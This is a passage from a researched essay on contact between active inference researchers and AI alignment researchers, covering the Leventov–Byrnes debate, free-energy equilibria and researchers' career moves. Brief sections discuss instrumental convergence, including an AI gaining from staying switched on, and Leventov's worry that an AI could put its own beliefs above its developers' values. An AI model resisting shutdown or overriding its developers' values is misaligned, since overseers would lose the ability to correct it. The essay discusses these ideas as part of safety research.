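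For that, researchers would need a model trained only to predict text, without rewards. They could let it control a feed, train its successor on the record of what happened, and repeat this for several generations. A model that learns from its own output may become repetitive simply by copying itself, so they would also need a comparison group whose records were used to train an unrelated model instead. If models increasingly chose the quiet feed when they learned from their own actions, but not when they learned from another model's, that would be good evidence for Kulveit's prediction.

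The reader who criticised his 2018 post proposed another experiment, meant for animals, that would be easier to run on software. While an agent works towards a goal, the experimenter makes its progress look worse than it is, then restores the true readings. An agent that wants the goal should carry on from where it actually is, while one that wants its predictions to come true might first go back to where it had believed it was. The reader warned that a sensible agent might also ease off when it learned it was ahead, so the experimenter would have to choose a task in which easing off and going back look different.

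## What did other alignment writers conclude after studying active inference?

Kulveit found active inference useful but doubted parts of it. Other alignment writers read much of the same literature and disagreed about whether the theory was useful at all. Roman Leventov, who co-wrote the workshop paper with Kulveit, recommended it to alignment researchers as a common language for describing agents. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for the sake of AI safety, decided that the free energy principle made the brain harder to understand. Leventov and Byrnes argued about this in early 2023, but they agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest.

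### Leventov on instrumental convergence

Leventov says in a comment under his *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) that he spent ten years as a software engineer and built several databases and distributed systems. He recommended a free textbook on active inference to forum readers because the theory seemed highly relevant to alignment and people there seldom mentioned it.

Leventov's main claim was that active inference formalises instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same means. For example, an AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power and from staying switched on. In active inference, an agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, but the theory doesn't specify how far ahead the agent should look. For an animal the natural limit is its lifetime,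 but an AI might run indefinitely, which would make the total expected free energy infinite. If one plan adds 0.1 a day and another adds 0.2, both totals are infinite, so they can't show which plan is better. The agent can still improve its position by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Since this would help whatever the agent preferred, Leventov equated instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy.

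That claim goes too far, because expected free energy depends on the agent's preferences. An agent that strongly prefers to be switched off at five o'clock would score best by letting it happen. The formula describes how an agent pursues any preferences, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about the means that most preferences have in common. One shared means does appear in the formula, because every active inference agent gets credit for expected information gain. But Millidge had already argued that this term doesn't follow from the free energy principle.

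Leventov didn't know whether an advanced AI would have to be an active inference agent. If it were, he thought it might come to believe, perhaps from reading the literature, that it was a free energy minimiser, and might put that belief above the values its developers had given it. He suggested building an AI that could perceive the world only by talking to people, though he hadn't reviewed what others had written about such systems.

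### What he wanted alignment researchers to study

In his open letter to the training programme now called MATS, Leventov complained that much alignment research on LessWrong built long arguments on intuition when it could have used established science. Newcomers took courses in machine-learning engineering, but he thought anyone not planning to work on interpretability should pay much more attention to cognitive science. He asked for seminars on the philosophy of science and on research strategy. In the discussion he suggested inviting Andy Clark, the philosopher who wrote *Surfing Uncertainty*, a book on predictive processing.

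One reader replied that the letter was "just wrong" in several ways, arguing that engineers have to think concretely and that people who write software can test their ideas very quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong. Someone from MATS replied that the programme already ran workshops on research strategy. They were intrigued by the idea of inviting Clark but worried that it would encourage people to imagine AI as human-like, and they praised Byrnes's research for avoiding this.

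Leventov limited his advice to theoretical research, so it is consistent with the experience of the PIBBSS fellows, who needed machine learning mainly for work on current AI systems. One of his reasons looks weaker now. He thought newcomers paid too much attention to language models, and he took seriously AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that within five years nobody would be using models that generate text one token at a time. The prediction runs until about 2028, but in late 2026 the leading systems are still language models.

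Leventov thought the field should develop perhaps five to seven theoretical approaches, or fewer, and apply them together rather than rely only on active inference.

### What Byrnes accepts and what he rejects

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuits that regulate the heart. He does believe that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, has a model that predicts sensory input, learns from its errors, and includes the person's own actions. He has no objection if the calculations turn out to include variational free energy. That would be a real hypothesis about one part of the brain, and it could be false.

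His main argument is that the principle applies to anything that keeps itself intact, so it can't explain how any particular thing does so. He imagines a simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would not need a model of its environment, yet the principle would apply to it just as it applies to a person. Anyone who says that agents learn models of the world "in order to minimise free energy" must therefore be relying on a further assumption.

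Byrnes accepts that a statement can be true by logic alone and still be useful. His example is Noether's theorem, by which every symmetry in the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity. A physicist who tried to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting in space keeps its angular momentum would more or less prove the theorem along the way. Byrnes knows of no claim about how the brain computes that requires the free energy principle in the same way.

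Byrnes says that even proponents of the free energy principle accept that it can't be falsified, and he names Friston and Millidge. Friston does concede this. Byrnes links to Millidge without quoting him, but his description of Millidge's view is plausible, because Millidge suggested the comparison with Noether's theorem to Friston, and no experiment can refute a theorem. Calling Millidge a proponent is questionable, since by 2023 he had criticised the principle's physics in print and was working at Conjecture.

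A commenter under the post added that a 2021 review by Millidge, Seth and Buckley lists several dozen assumptions behind the principle, including that the environment is in a steady state. If the principle does depend on these assumptions, only the theorem is unfalsifiable. The claim that a brain and its surroundings meet the assumptions is empirical and could be false.

Byrnes also thinks the vocabulary makes control systems harder to reason about. In active inference, one can say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and uses the heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on. These questions are easy to answer in terms of feedback, but he bets that someone thinking in terms of prediction would struggle. He once designed an unusually complicated control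 system and says active inference would not have helped. He also complains that using "predict" for both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer hides what is special about the cortex, which can build detailed models and consult them when planning.

### Where Leventov's reply meets the argument

Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answered within days and found none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong. Byrnes had challenged readers to name something that needed the principle, and Leventov offered DishBrain, an experiment in which human or rodent neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes, controlled a simulated game of Pong. The neurons appeared to improve within five minutes, and it mattered that the feedback depended on what they did. Leventov thought this would be hard to explain without active inference. The experimenters did use the theory,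 so it helped to suggest a good experiment. But Byrnes had asked for a claim that is easier to state with the free energy principle than without it, and "these cells learn from structured feedback" is no easier to state with it.

The two narrowed their disagreement in the comments. Byrnes asked whether it was unhelpful, or even incorrect, to call a real thermostat an active inference system. Leventov agreed that it was unhelpful but not that it was incorrect, because he regards active inference as a more general description that includes simple feedback. They also discussed an imaginary lizard that keeps warm by reinforcement learning. Leventov first objected that Byrnes had no right to assume the lizard learned this way, then realised that Byrnes had invented the lizard with that algorithm in its brain, and accepted that describing the algorithm was more precise.

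Leventov's largest concession is that the free energy principle alone is not a theory of agency, because it covers only a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. He finds that the literature obscures this step, and prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. This grants Byrnes most of his main argument but also limits it, since showing that the principle is empty doesn't show that active inference is. Byrnes acknowledged this, telling Leventov that he was arguably not one of the people the post criticised. But Byrnes still wanted an example of something that keeps itself intact without being an active inference agent. If a room with a thermostat counts as such an agent, it is hard to see what the theory excludes.

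They made less progress on whether to treat perception and action together. Byrnes argues that the two can't use the same algorithm. When a ball fails to bounce, a person sees what she should have predicted, but when an action turns out badly, she doesn't see what she should have done instead. Leventov accepts that brains nearly always carry out the two separately, but says researchers should also study them together, because perception exists to guide action. Both can be right. Byrnes's argument is strong for choosing a plan, but weaker for movements like reaching for a cup, where the error in the arm's position already shows which way to move.

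The underlying disagreement is about what alignment needs. Leventov points out that nobody knows how the first artificial general intelligence will work, so he wants concepts that apply to any agent. In active inference, a goal is a belief about the future, whether the system learned from rewards or from text. Byrnes told another commenter that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict what it would do without deciding whether it had beliefs. But nobody yet understands in that much detail what large trained networks have learned, so his approach can't yet be used on the systems people most want to predict. Leventov's approach isn't sufficient either, because a description that fits every agent doesn't distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones.

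### A safety proposal and an objection

The same commenter suggested a use for active inference that draws on Millidge's research. Developers would record what people do in some area of work and what results. They would train an AI to match this distribution of actions and outcomes by minimising Millidge's alternative objective, the free energy of the expected future. They would then shift the distribution of outcomes slightly towards better ones while keeping the distribution of actions the same, so that the AI would have no reason to do anything drastic.

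Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that anyone could collect the data. Much of what people do is invisible, such as deciding what to think about next, and even a visible movement might be deliberate or accidental. An AI meant to invent things would also need to go beyond anything in the records. Keeping its actions within the human range makes it safe but would also stop it from trying anything new.

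Byrnes also thought active inference would encourage wishful thinking. People don't keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding a wad of cash. He thinks this is because the brain corrects its model of the world by checking predictions, and learns what to want separately, from reward. Active inference puts beliefs and desires into one set of predictions, which he expects to make wishful thinking much worse. This is a stronger form of Millidge's 2020 worry about biased world models.

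Byrnes says that much of his later progress came from unlearning the ideas in *Surfing Uncertainty*, one of the first books he read on the subject. He names Millidge among the people who had patiently tried to explain the free energy principle to him. At the end of 2023 he was still writing about the brain and AI safety on the forum.

### Leventov's own reservation

Leventov ended his reply with an objection Byrnes had not made. He called active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency because of intrinsic contextuality, which means an agent's beliefs may not fit together into one consistent set of probabilities.

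Suppose a woman answers two of three yes-or-no questions each day and, whichever two she gets, always says yes to one and no to the other. No fixed set of three answers could produce this, because at least two of the three must match. Choosing at random among several such sets doesn't help either. An agent with a single probability distribution over all three answers could therefore never behave as she does.

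The obvious explanation is that hearing one question changes her answer to the other. A modeller could handle that by treating each pair of questions as a different situation. Leventov's objection concerns any inconsistency that remains after allowing for that influence, which he thought would require the mathematics of quantum theory to describe. He considered using two active inference models of the same organism, with the context deciding which one acts, but found the idea slippery. Leventov and Byrnes didn't settle how often people or AI systems show this kind of inconsistency, which determines how much the objection matters. Leventov compared active inference to Newton's mechanics, which is wrong in general but still very useful.

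He also warned that his understanding had changed considerably within a few weeks and that much of what he had written earlier could be wrong. But he didn't give up the theory, and nine months later, in December 2023, he co-authored the workshop paper that Kulveit discussed with Filan.

In January 2025, Leventov's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum still described him as an independent researcher of ethics, AI safety and the effects of AI. His posts there cover broader subjects than active inference. In one, he argues that AI romantic partners will harm society without regulation, and in another he asks whether private AI research has already made independent safety research ineffective. There is no sign that he took a position in either field, so he remains a case of adoption.

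### Did Sennesh leave alignment for neuroscience?

Eli Sennesh is the most likely example of someone going the other way, from alignment discussions to academic research on the predictive brain. He commented on LessWrong and later did a doctorate in this area, but his comments there on Friston are about neuroscience. He thought Friston's theory had a lot to offer biology but was "a hot mess" as psychology. He compared explaining the mind with it to explaining a desktop computer by saying that its circuits satisfy logical formulas, which is true whatever program the computer runs. He recommended learning the theory as a language for reading other people's papers.

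Sennesh, too, describes a career that began outside alignment. He told Middlebrooks (2025), in *Eli Sennesh talks about bridging predictive coding and NeuroAI*, that he trained in computer science and became interested in probabilistic models of how people learn concepts. A colleague at an electronics company mentioned Friston to him at about the time *Surfing Uncertainty* came out. He "went absolutely wild" for the book, which led him to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's work on emotion, and he joined her research group after sending a cold email. He says he wanted to know why things feel like anything and why organisms choose one behaviour over another. The Org's career profile, *Eli Sennesh*, lists a doctorate in computer science from Northeastern University and a postdoctoral post at Vanderbilt starting in October 2023.

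At Vanderbilt, Sennesh moved from theory to experiments, which made him more cautious. In one experiment, animals see three identical patterns followed by a different one until they expect the change. Occasionally the fourth pattern matches the first three, and a stronger response to this unexpected repetition is supposed to indicate surprise. Sennesh doubts that it does, because the flashing patterns are designed to excite the visual cortex as strongly as possible. In predictive coding, that means producing as much error as possible, so an unexpected repetition may add little. He found nothing in the first test of his own theory, although a later analysis may complicate that result.

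He also criticises a common simplification in Friston's models, which is to treat the brain's beliefs about different things as independent. A person who knows that exactly one of two covered cups contains tea also knows that finding tea in the first rules it out in the second. If her beliefs about the cups were independent, at 50 per cent each, she would give a 25 per cent chance to tea in both and a 25 per cent chance to tea in neither.

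When Middlebrooks asked whether prediction was a major function of the brain, Sennesh would say so only of the sensory cortex. Incoming signals arrive in the fourth of the cortex's six layers, and he doesn't see how the standard circuit for predictive coding could work in areas where that layer is thin or missing. He is more cautious than Byrnes, who accepts prediction throughout the cortex, although Byrnes means prediction in general and Sennesh means one proposed circuit.

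Sennesh moved from software engineering to neuroscience, but his record doesn't establish that he ever worked on alignment. He did help the two communities talk to each other, since Byrnes thanks him and Millidge for explaining the free energy principle.

### Ngo and Pang

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, is looking for a "scale-free" theory of agents that would describe the parts of a mind, a whole person and a group of people in the same way. In 2025 he wrote that he was mostly trying to extend existing mathematical frameworks, particularly active inference and ideas related to geometric rationality. Geometric rationality favours multiplying the interests of different parties over adding them. If two parties share ten units, every split adds up to ten, but an equal split gives the largest product, 25, and giving everything to one party gives a product of zero.

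One problem Ngo hopes to solve involves an agent that chooses between five dollars and ten by proving statements about its own decision. If the agent becomes certain that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in formal logic because the first half is false. The agent could use this statement to justify taking the five. Ngo imagines giving each option to a separate part of the agent, and wants a theory of how the parts must reason about each other for the whole to choose well. Kulveit's group wants something similar from active inference. So far Ngo has taken a starting point from active inference but reported no result that depends on it.

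Ka Wang Pang got funding to study the free energy principle for alignment. Pang's proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning*, was to use the principle to compare deep learning with human learning. People can be honest, trusting and willing to accept correction, and Pang hoped that a theory covering both kinds of learner would help developers build AI with the same qualities. Pang also worried that AI that resembles the brain more than language models do might arrive soon, and intended the project as a precaution.

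The proposal received a 2025 grant from ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and ARIA funded the work until the end of April 2026. Pang reports that the project is complete and that its questions became the basis for a 2026 PIBBSS fellowship. Pang is therefore one PIBBSS fellow with a documented interest in the free energy principle, though the proposal doesn't show any earlier training in active inference. The final outputs went to ARIA, and the public update doesn't describe the findings.

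## Did contact between the two communities grow after the moves?

Contact between the two communities grew a little, mostly through people who stayed in their own fields. The clearest case is a 2024 collaboration between alignment researchers in Prague, game theorists at Oxford and active inference researchers. Nobody known to have changed fields took part.

### What would count as contact

If a researcher's move brought the fields together, we would expect them to keep writing papers with former colleagues on questions that matter to both fields. Researchers in each field would cite the other's work and reply to it in the other field's venues. Some people would return to their old field or hold posts in both. If the move only took the researcher out of the old field, they would stop publishing there, and none of their former colleagues would take an interest in the new one.

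The topics of the joint papers matter. A former neuroscientist who finishes a neuroscience paper with old friends stays in touch with them, but alignment researchers learn nothing from the paper.

Citations and shared ideas are also hard to interpret. LessWrong's page *free energy principle* cites Friston, Da Costa and Millidge, and includes a warning that the principle's assumptions may restrict its use on real systems. The page shows that alignment researchers can find the literature, but it doesn't show that anyone's move led them to it. In the other direction, Da Costa and colleagues compare amortised and iterative inference to fast and slow thinking. Millidge had brought the same distinction to the alignment forum, but Da Costa and colleagues could just as easily have found it in machine learning.

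### How long Millidge's papers took to appear

A forum post can go up as soon as it is written, while a journal article can take years to appear. Someone who leaves neuroscience for alignment will therefore seem active in both fields for a while, even if they have stopped working in neuroscience.

Millidge lists 14 publications from 2023 and 2024 that are not about language models. At least six go back to 2022 or earlier. Three of those came out as preprints in 2022, including the paper with Bogacz's group whose claim about faster training Innocenti later tested. One of the three took 16 months from preprint to journal, and another took at least 22. A paper that Millidge submitted just before he left Oxford in September 2022 could easily have appeared in mid-2024. His April 2024 paper with the same group, on how predictive coding networks predict sequences, may be an example.

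Preprints give a better idea of when someone did the work. Millidge co-wrote one from June 2023 about inferring causes with predictive coding, and a March 2024 review of neuroscience-inspired machine learning. In 2023 he also wrote a workshop paper with Buckley and Miguel de Llanza Varona from the Sussex group. He was evidently still working with people from his old field about 18 months after leaving Oxford, but none of the 14 titles mentions alignment, and none of the named co-authors is a colleague from his alignment jobs. His CV ends in 2024, so it doesn't show whether he has continued since.

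At least one of Millidge's collaborators, N. Alonso, also changed subject, though not to alignment. The two wrote about the theory behind training predictive coding networks in 2022, then wrote two papers in 2024 about memory and long texts in language models.

### Agents that settle into each other's predictions

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Millidge did not write, is the best evidence of contact. It examines what happens when several agents interact and none has the time or computing power to find its ideal move. Hyland and colleagues presented it at "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment", a workshop at a large machine-learning conference.

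Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The concept assumes that every player can work out the best reply to the others. In the new framework, each agent has beliefs about how events will unfold and a biased model of how it would like them to unfold. Its free energy measures the gap between the two. In a free-energy equilibrium, every agent has made its own free energy as low as it can, given what the others are doing. The framework also allows for agents with mistaken models of the world.

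Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Two friends have agreed to meet but have forgotten to say at which of two cafés. Each gets 2 points if they meet at the better café, 1 if they meet at the worse one, and nothing if they miss each other. Left to habit, each would pick at random, and it takes some effort to do anything else. One can write each friend's free energy as:

F = KL[choice || habit] − β × expected points

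"Choice" is the friend's probability of going to each café, and β sets how much the points matter compared with the effort. When β is 0, the friend follows habit. When β is very large, the friend chooses the best reply, as in ordinary game theory. If the other friend goes to the better café with probability p, F is lowest when the odds of choosing that café are e^(β(3p − 1)) to 1. At equilibrium, each friend correctly predicts the other's probabilities.

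| β | Chance that each friend goes to the better café |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | Almost 100%, or less than 1% |

When β is 1 and each friend expects the other to choose the better café 80 per cent of the time, the odds of each choosing it are about 4 to 1, which is 80 per cent again. When β is 5, there are two stable equilibria. In one, the friends nearly always meet at the better café. In the other, they nearly always meet at the worse one, because each correctly expects the other to be there.

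An equilibrium can therefore be stable without being good for anyone. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), an active inference paper that uses the concept, warns of equilibria in which a few agents control the rest and leave them worse off. It calls for research on which equilibria are better for society and how incentives could lead people to them. Da Costa and his co-authors are more hopeful. They cite simulations in which whole populations settle into a free-energy equilibrium by coming to share the same model and preferences. But they add that this might take as long as evolution, which is longer than AI developers can wait.

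Hyland and colleagues also compare these equilibria with what would happen if the agents minimised their total free energy together. For the friends, with β at 1, this raises the chance of choosing the better café from 80 to 98 per cent. When each friend minimises only their own free energy, both make too little effort, because each gets only half the benefit of the effort they make. Economists who study mechanism design try to write rules that close gaps like this one. The same approach might help when a person and an AI system each act sensibly on their own predictions but do badly together.

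A companion paper, *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, 2024), models how a single agent of this kind makes decisions. One parameter sets how rational the agent is, from highly irrational to perfectly rational, much as β does for the friends. The model is meant to reproduce curiosity and the gap between what people intend to do and what they do.

### Who brought the two sides together

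*Free-Energy Equilibria* has eight authors, including Kulveit and Gavenčiak from alignment and Da Costa and Conor Heins from active inference. In *David Hyland*, the lead author, Hyland, describes his work on game theory, bounded rationality and human cognition. He did his doctorate at Oxford under two of the other authors, Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez, and stayed there as a postdoc. None of the eight is known to have left one field for the other.

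Millidge could have helped indirectly. He had published with both Da Costa and Heins, and in 2022 he and Heins co-authored pymdp, a software library for active inference, with others. But there is no sign that he introduced either of them to Kulveit's group. The acknowledgements in Da Costa's 2024 alignment proposal list 25 people for discussions and hosting, including Heins and Tschantz, but not Millidge. His absence is weak evidence, since acknowledgements often leave people out.

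Hyland, Gavenčiak and Da Costa co-wrote all three of these 2024 papers (the two workshop papers and the alignment proposal). The papers have 13 authors between them, but they are better counted as one collaboration than as three separate contacts. If those three researchers stopped working together, much of the joint research would probably stop too.

Other researchers have begun to use the idea. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) cite *Free-Energy Equilibria* in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, their study of active inference agents playing games with several Nash equilibria. They found that the group's total expected free energy was not necessarily as low as it could be, as in the café problem. Their paper and the one on social power both belong to the active inference literature, so neither shows that alignment researchers have taken up the idea.

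### Joint work since 2024

The collaboration has been less visible since then. ML Anthology's page for Jan Kulveit lists one conference paper from 2025, about people gradually losing power to AI, and none of its other authors had worked on the two joint papers. The page lists machine-learning publications, so it could easily miss a journal article or unfinished work. The other joint paper from 2025 is *AI in a vat*, by Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri.

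More of the recent activity comes from active inference researchers working on alignment themselves. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes a system of many agents that keep their beliefs and preferences separate and express both in ordinary language, so people can check them. This would partly answer Byrnes's complaint that active inference mixes what an agent believes with what it wants. The paper offers a design and a research plan but no test of a working system.

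In January 2026, speakers from Canada, Oxford and London discussed "The Active Inference Pathway to Alignment" with researchers and students from across Yorkshire, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *The first Hallam Winter Seminar on Intelligence* (2026). The university says this approach treats alignment as a problem of people and machines inferring things about each other. It does not name the speakers, so active inference researchers may have discussed alignment without any alignment researchers present.

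The Active Inference Institute, which runs reading groups, livestreams and research fellowships, mentions several similar projects in its newsletters. In the *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Hongju Pae presents research on subjectivity in artificial systems as a possible foundation for alignment. She raised $20,255 from the public for it, according to the *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The March issue also announces a fellowship for Mahault Albarracin, who co-wrote the VERSES white paper, to set up an "Active Inference Alignment Coalition" of several universities. The coalition could become the broadest link yet between the fields, but the newsletter gives only its title and doesn't name the universities.

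Alignment is still a minor subject in the active inference community. Of the roughly 50 updates in the Active Inference Institute's newsletters from March to June, only two are clearly about aligning AI with people. One is about Albarracin's coalition. The other, in the *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), is about a paper on morality and culture meant to provide a basis for AI aligned with human cultural values. Many of the rest concern consciousness, robots, mental health or software.

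The active inference community looks busy. Heins released version 1.0.0 of pymdp in March, a weekly group is reading a new textbook for engineers, and the seventh international workshop on active inference is due to open in Madrid on 14 October. The Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists Laukkonen as a co-author of a new paper on the physics of emptiness, so he has not left his old subject for alignment. But the institute asks people to send in their own news, which favours new projects over departures. The institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) does not mention VERSES, which announced that month that it was dropping its AI work.

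### The record person by person

The table applies the tests to the people with the clearest links to both fields.

| Person | Main position | Contact with the other field | Signs of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millidge | Left active inference for alignment in September 2022, then alignment for industry in July 2023 | Alignment posts up to 2026, but no known joint paper on alignment with former colleagues | Old-field papers listed up to 2024, some of them delayed |
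| Baltieri | Moved away from active inference in November 2021, without taking an alignment post | Talks to alignment researchers in 2023, paper on testing AI in 2025 | Active inference is no longer his main subject |
| Rosas | Kept his university posts while receiving AI safety funding | Paper on testing AI in 2025 | None |
| Kulveit | In alignment, and writing about active inference since 2018 | Two joint papers in 2024 | 2025 conference paper has different co-authors |
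| Gavenčiak | In alignment | Three joint papers in 2024 | None known |
| Da Costa | In active inference | Three joint papers in 2024 | None known |
| Heins | In active inference | One joint paper in 2024 | None, released pymdp 1.0.0 in 2026 |
| Tschantz | In active inference | Commented on Kulveit's 2023 post | None known |
| Laukkonen | In active inference | Paper on alignment in 2025 | None, new paper in his old field in 2026 |
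| Leventov | Independent, with no post in either field | Workshop paper with Kulveit in December 2023 | Writing about broader subjects by January 2025 |
| Sennesh | Went from software to neuroscience, postdoc since October 2023 | Helped Byrnes understand the free energy principle | No alignment work to leave |

Of these eleven people, only Millidge took an alignment post after working mainly on active inference, and one case can't show what effect such moves usually have. He explained active inference to alignment researchers and kept working with former colleagues, but he does not seem to have brought the two groups together on a shared project.

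Baltieri is a better example of someone who created contact after leaving active inference. He co-wrote a paper that applies knowledge from his old field to a problem in AI safety, and the authors thank people in both communities. But his co-author Rosas already held posts in both fields, so Baltieri's move may not have been necessary. The 2024 collaboration did not require anyone to move between the fields.

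Contact had also begun before Millidge changed fields. Kulveit was writing about active inference in 2018, nearly four years before Millidge joined Conjecture. Millidge's move may still have made later conversations easier.

### Did industry draw people out of both fields?

Another possible explanation for the moves is hiring by companies that build language models. They needed people who understood probability and could program neural networks, and researchers in both fields had these skills. If this demand was the main cause, one would expect people to leave both active inference and alignment for jobs in industry, and to use their machine-learning skills there more than their theories of agents.

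Millidge's career fits this well. He left neuroscience for an alignment job studying language models, then left alignment for a company that builds them. Demand for people who understood these models may explain even his first move.

Baltieri's career fits less well. He stopped working on language models in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Tschantz worked for a company that wanted an alternative to large language models. Candice Pattisapu, who co-wrote Da Costa's alignment proposal, now works at Noumenal. The June newsletter links to a magazine profile of her about "robot brain technology".

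People have also moved from industry into academic research. Paul Kinghorn, listed as a postdoctoral fellow at the Buckley Lab, spent 30 years in finance before studying predictive coding at Sussex. Buckley worked in the computer games industry before his doctorate. A job in industry doesn't always mean leaving active inference, either. Ryan Singh, a doctoral student in the lab, has worked part-time as an AI research scientist while doing a thesis on active inference and related theories.

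Waymo has advertised a research job in London for which it preferred people with experience of active inference, modern AI models or traffic safety research. The advertisement, *Safety Researcher, Computational Behavior Modeling* (2026), offered £113,000 to £119,000 a year to model how road users think and behave. Applicants needed a doctorate and at least five years' experience of modelling human or animal behaviour.

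Waymo, which runs driverless cars, already uses related ideas to judge how well its software avoids crashes. Its ReD (Reference Driver) model represents a careful and competent human driver (Waymo, 2026). Researchers can compare what the software does in a dangerous situation with what such a person would do. The model comes from a line of work that treats driving as minimising surprise and includes an earlier active inference model of how drivers adapt.

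This is AI safety in an ordinary sense, because it concerns whether a machine will hit someone. But the theory describes the human driver and does not determine the car's goals, so a researcher who took the job would not be moving into alignment as defined here. The advertisement shows that industry will pay for skills in active inference as well as general machine learning, but it is only one job, and VERSES had employed many more people.

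In the available cases, industry explains Millidge's career better than it explains most of the others. But the table leaves out anyone who took a job at an AI company and never wrote about alignment, and the explanation is mostly about those people. Testing it would require knowing where everyone from a few active inference and alignment groups went, including those who stopped publishing.
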